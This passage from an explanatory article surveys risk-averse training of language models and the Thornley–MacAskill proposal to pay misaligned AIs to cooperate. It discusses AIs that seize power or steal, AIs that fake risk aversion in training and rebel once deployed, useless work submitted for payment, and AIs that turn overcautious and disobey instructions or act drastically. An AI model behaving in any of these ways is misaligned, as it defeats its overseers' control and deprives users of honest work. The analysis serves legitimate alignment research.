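| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Trained separately for the tested level | 8.58 / 9.21 | 0.68 / 0.91 | −0.104 / −0.079 |
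| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

The single adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each risk level. Training was essential, since the original model scored only 0.98 on Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2 when its prompt stated the risk level.

The table also suggests that an adjustable α is often unnecessary. On Safe-RLHF and toxicity, the model trained only at α = 0.1 was close to the best at both levels, so risk-averse training barely reduced performance. The trade-off is clearer on film reviews, but most of the differences there are within the spread between training runs, about 0.25.

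There is a mathematical reason to expect little trade-off under this objective. The policy with the highest mean regularised reward gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). Substituting this policy into the definition of G gives

$$G(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Its CVaR therefore equals its mean at every α. Since a CVaR can never exceed the mean, no other policy does better at any α. If the model can represent this policy, the risk-neutral optimum is also the risk-averse one.

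For example, suppose the original model gives a polite response with a score of 1 in 90 percent of cases and a toxic one with a score of −1 in the rest. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the toxic response about once in 490 times. Because the toxic response is now rarer than in the original model, the penalty term adds 1.95 to its score of −1. Its regularised reward is therefore 0.95, the same as for the polite response, so lowering α does not make the optimal policy give the toxic response less often.

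The differences in the table must then come from the limits of a small model and its training. A low α focuses training more on failures, which is useful in practice but doesn't change the ideal policy. To make α change the ideal policy, a designer could apply CVaR to the score r alone and subtract the penalty separately.

### Mistakes in the reward model

All these objectives depend on a reward model that scores rare harms correctly. If it gives dangerous medical advice a high score, that advice never enters the tail, and lowering α doesn't help. CVaR also magnifies the effect of the opposite mistake. If the reward model wrongly gives its lowest scores to harmless responses that make up 2 percent of all responses, they make up 40 percent of the tail at α = 0.05, and much of the training goes into removing them.

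A bad response can also score well. In an example from Chaudhary and colleagues, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then begins a sentence about the acting. The risk-averse model continued the sentence with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored well for sentiment but made no sense as part of the review.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their models mainly with reward models and that human ratings would be valuable. They also had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the responses. On Safe-RLHF, it chose the separately trained models' responses in 52 to 56 percent of comparisons, which agrees with the scores. Liu and colleagues leave open how a company should choose α, and warn that someone could raise it to weaken a model's caution. They recommend restricting users to a tested range of α in high-stakes uses.

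The human comparisons behind a reward model can be wrong too, sometimes deliberately. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied an adversary who can reverse up to C comparisons over K episodes. Their bound on regret has the form

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly the comparisons reflect differences in reward. At α = 0.05, the first term is 4.5 times its risk-neutral size, but the term for reversed comparisons is 20 times as large, because CVaR can multiply the weight of a trajectory by 1/α. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about poorly understood features, where one false answer could do the most damage. In simulations of four kinds of attack,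 it had lower regret than a version without these weights. The theory assumes a linear reward and a known limit on C, so it's a guide to the danger more than a method ready for language models.

### Models that prefer safe options

The other kind of risk aversion concerns what a model chooses when offered a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The sure amount that a model finds as good as the gamble is its certainty equivalent, and the lower it is, the more risk-averse the model. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which their method counts as risk-neutral. The researchers think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value, often ignoring what the gamble is about.

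Anthropic's recent models are exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it received the questions together or separately. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. Greater capability therefore doesn't always lead to risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that they tested only even odds and that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

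### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers deliberately make AI systems risk-averse. The proposal is meant for cases where training goes wrong and produces a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to seize power because it has little to lose. Paying it to cooperate, and letting it spend the payment mostly as it liked, would give it something to lose.

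Paying a risk-neutral AI not to rebel would take an absurdly large offer. If it believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning all the resources in the universe, only an offer of more than half of those resources would dissuade it. Even if people were willing to pay that much, the AI might not believe them, and the payment would make it dangerously powerful.

Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to value their own wealth w, in dollars, roughly according to

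$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

This is the exponential utility behind the entropic risk measure. It can never exceed 1, so boundless wealth is worth hardly more than a thousand dollars. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, a 50 percent chance of boundless resources has an expected utility of 0.5. A 51 percent chance of $394 is just as good, since

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-3.94})\approx 0.50$$

More generally, let q be the probability that a rebellion succeeds and p the probability that people keep their promise. The payment that makes the AI indifferent is

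$$x=100\,\ln\frac{p}{p-q}\qquad(p>q)$$

With q = 0.5, the AI must be offered at least $81 if p, the probability it assigns to the promise being kept, is 0.9, and at least $622 if p is 0.501. No payment is enough if p is no higher than q, so trust matters far more than the size of the offer.

A present value of $394 corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, as a margin for error and because AIs may have moral status. They also propose paying for specific services, such as an AI's admission that it is misaligned, or honest effort on a task that would make rebellion harder. If a task lowered the AI's chance of rebelling successfully from 50 to 49 percent, an AI with this utility function would want about $2 to do it, while a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe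 as payment.

The exponential form has practical advantages. The AI's choices don't change as it gets richer, because extra wealth multiplies every term e^(−0.01w) by the same factor. Trainers can therefore judge those choices without knowing what the AI owns. An AI that turns down one gamble also turns down the sum of any number of independent gambles like it, so facing the choice repeatedly, or alongside many copies of itself, gives it no reason to start gambling. This is also why the entropic measure favoured the detour for any number of trips through the maze.

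#### Too much aversion

An AI that cares only about certainty can prefer stealing a small amount to cooperating for a larger but less likely reward. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. With the suggested risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, theft has an expected utility of only 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With a coefficient of 0.1, theft has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperation 0.51, so it steals. The preference switches at about 0.072, roughly seven times the suggested value.

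Developers have more room to err toward too little risk aversion. With a coefficient of 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the payment in the first example rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill argue that this could still be affordable for very capable systems. Developers therefore don't have to set the coefficient precisely.

### Would such an AI be useful?

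A risk-averse assistant might refuse worthwhile risks on its user's behalf. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be averse to risking its own resources, not those it manages. Hedge fund traders are usually averse to risking their own money, but their bonuses lead them to take risks with the fund's money. Developers could likewise design an AI's pay to encourage whatever attitude to risk the task requires.

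The comparison is convincing where the employer can measure results, as a fund can, but weaker for AI safety research, where a misaligned AI could be paid for plausible but useless work. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, debates between AIs, and delaying payment until people have learned to judge the work. In their example, a five-year delay raises the payment that must be promised from $394 to about $633. Delayed payment also requires the AI to believe that people will eventually be able to evaluate the work and will still be willing to pay.

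They concede that a harder problem arises if the AI cares directly about something like human welfare. Aversion to catastrophes could then lead it to disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of one, or even to take drastic action to prevent one. They think this kind of risk aversion suits AIs whose main aim is to follow instructions within set limits, and advise against combining it with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

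The proposal also can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. If q is 0.999, the AI must be more than 99.9% sure that it can trust its developers. Thornley and MacAskill answer that weaker AIs will probably come first and could help align the stronger ones. The benefit then depends on how much useful work developers can buy before the stronger AIs arrive.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

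Developers can safely offer an AI real gambles only when the stakes are low, but the proposal matters most when an AI could seize enormous resources. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high stakes. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of at most $100. They then offered it a choice between a likely modest payoff, labelled "cooperate", and a less likely but astronomically large one. The stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude.

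| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training, which adds questions with equally good options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity | 39% |

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, the figure was 2.45 percent at baseline and about 65 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The effect also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models.

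This is substantial generalisation, but a model that takes the safe option 70 percent of the time is a poor safeguard. If it had a 70 percent chance of resisting each of ten independent opportunities to rebel, it would resist all ten only about 3 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the behaviour isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. The choices were also hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of how a model would act if it had a real opportunity to rebel.

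A model could choose correctly at these stakes without having learned the intended utility function. When every prize is enormous, the function is almost flat, so the right answer is usually the option with the smaller chance of a bad outcome. A model could follow that rule and still misjudge moderate gambles. For example, the intended agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should prefer the gamble to a sure $37 but prefer a sure $39 to the gamble.

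In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a general disposition instead of answers to lottery questions. They wrote short "constitutions" with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of a model had the constitution in its prompt and acted as a teacher. Another copy, without the constitution, responded to open-ended situations and learned to match the teacher's probabilities on those responses. The training included no choices between two options with explicit numerical probabilities.

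They then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words like "unlikely" or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained by the older methods of Zhang and colleagues. Without a menu of options, the models trained by the older methods often put the whole budget into the gamble, which suggests they had partly learned the format of the questions. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

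The character-trained version of the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, and theft becomes more attractive as a model errs in that direction. Training also unintentionally made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could matter for an AI that is paid years later. General knowledge scores barely changed.

A more serious worry about generalisation is that an AI that already wants vast resources, and understands that it is in training, could fake risk aversion until it is deployed and then rebel. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method would fail against such an AI, but argue that training for risk aversion makes one less likely to develop. Risk aversion is a simple target, and trainers can calculate the right answer to every gamble. It is also a broad target, since even an AI that wants paperclips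 is acceptable if it would settle for a modest, reliable supply. These are reasons to expect that training for risk aversion is more likely to work than training an AI to have exactly the right goals. The experiments so far can't confirm this, because none used a model known to be hiding its goals.
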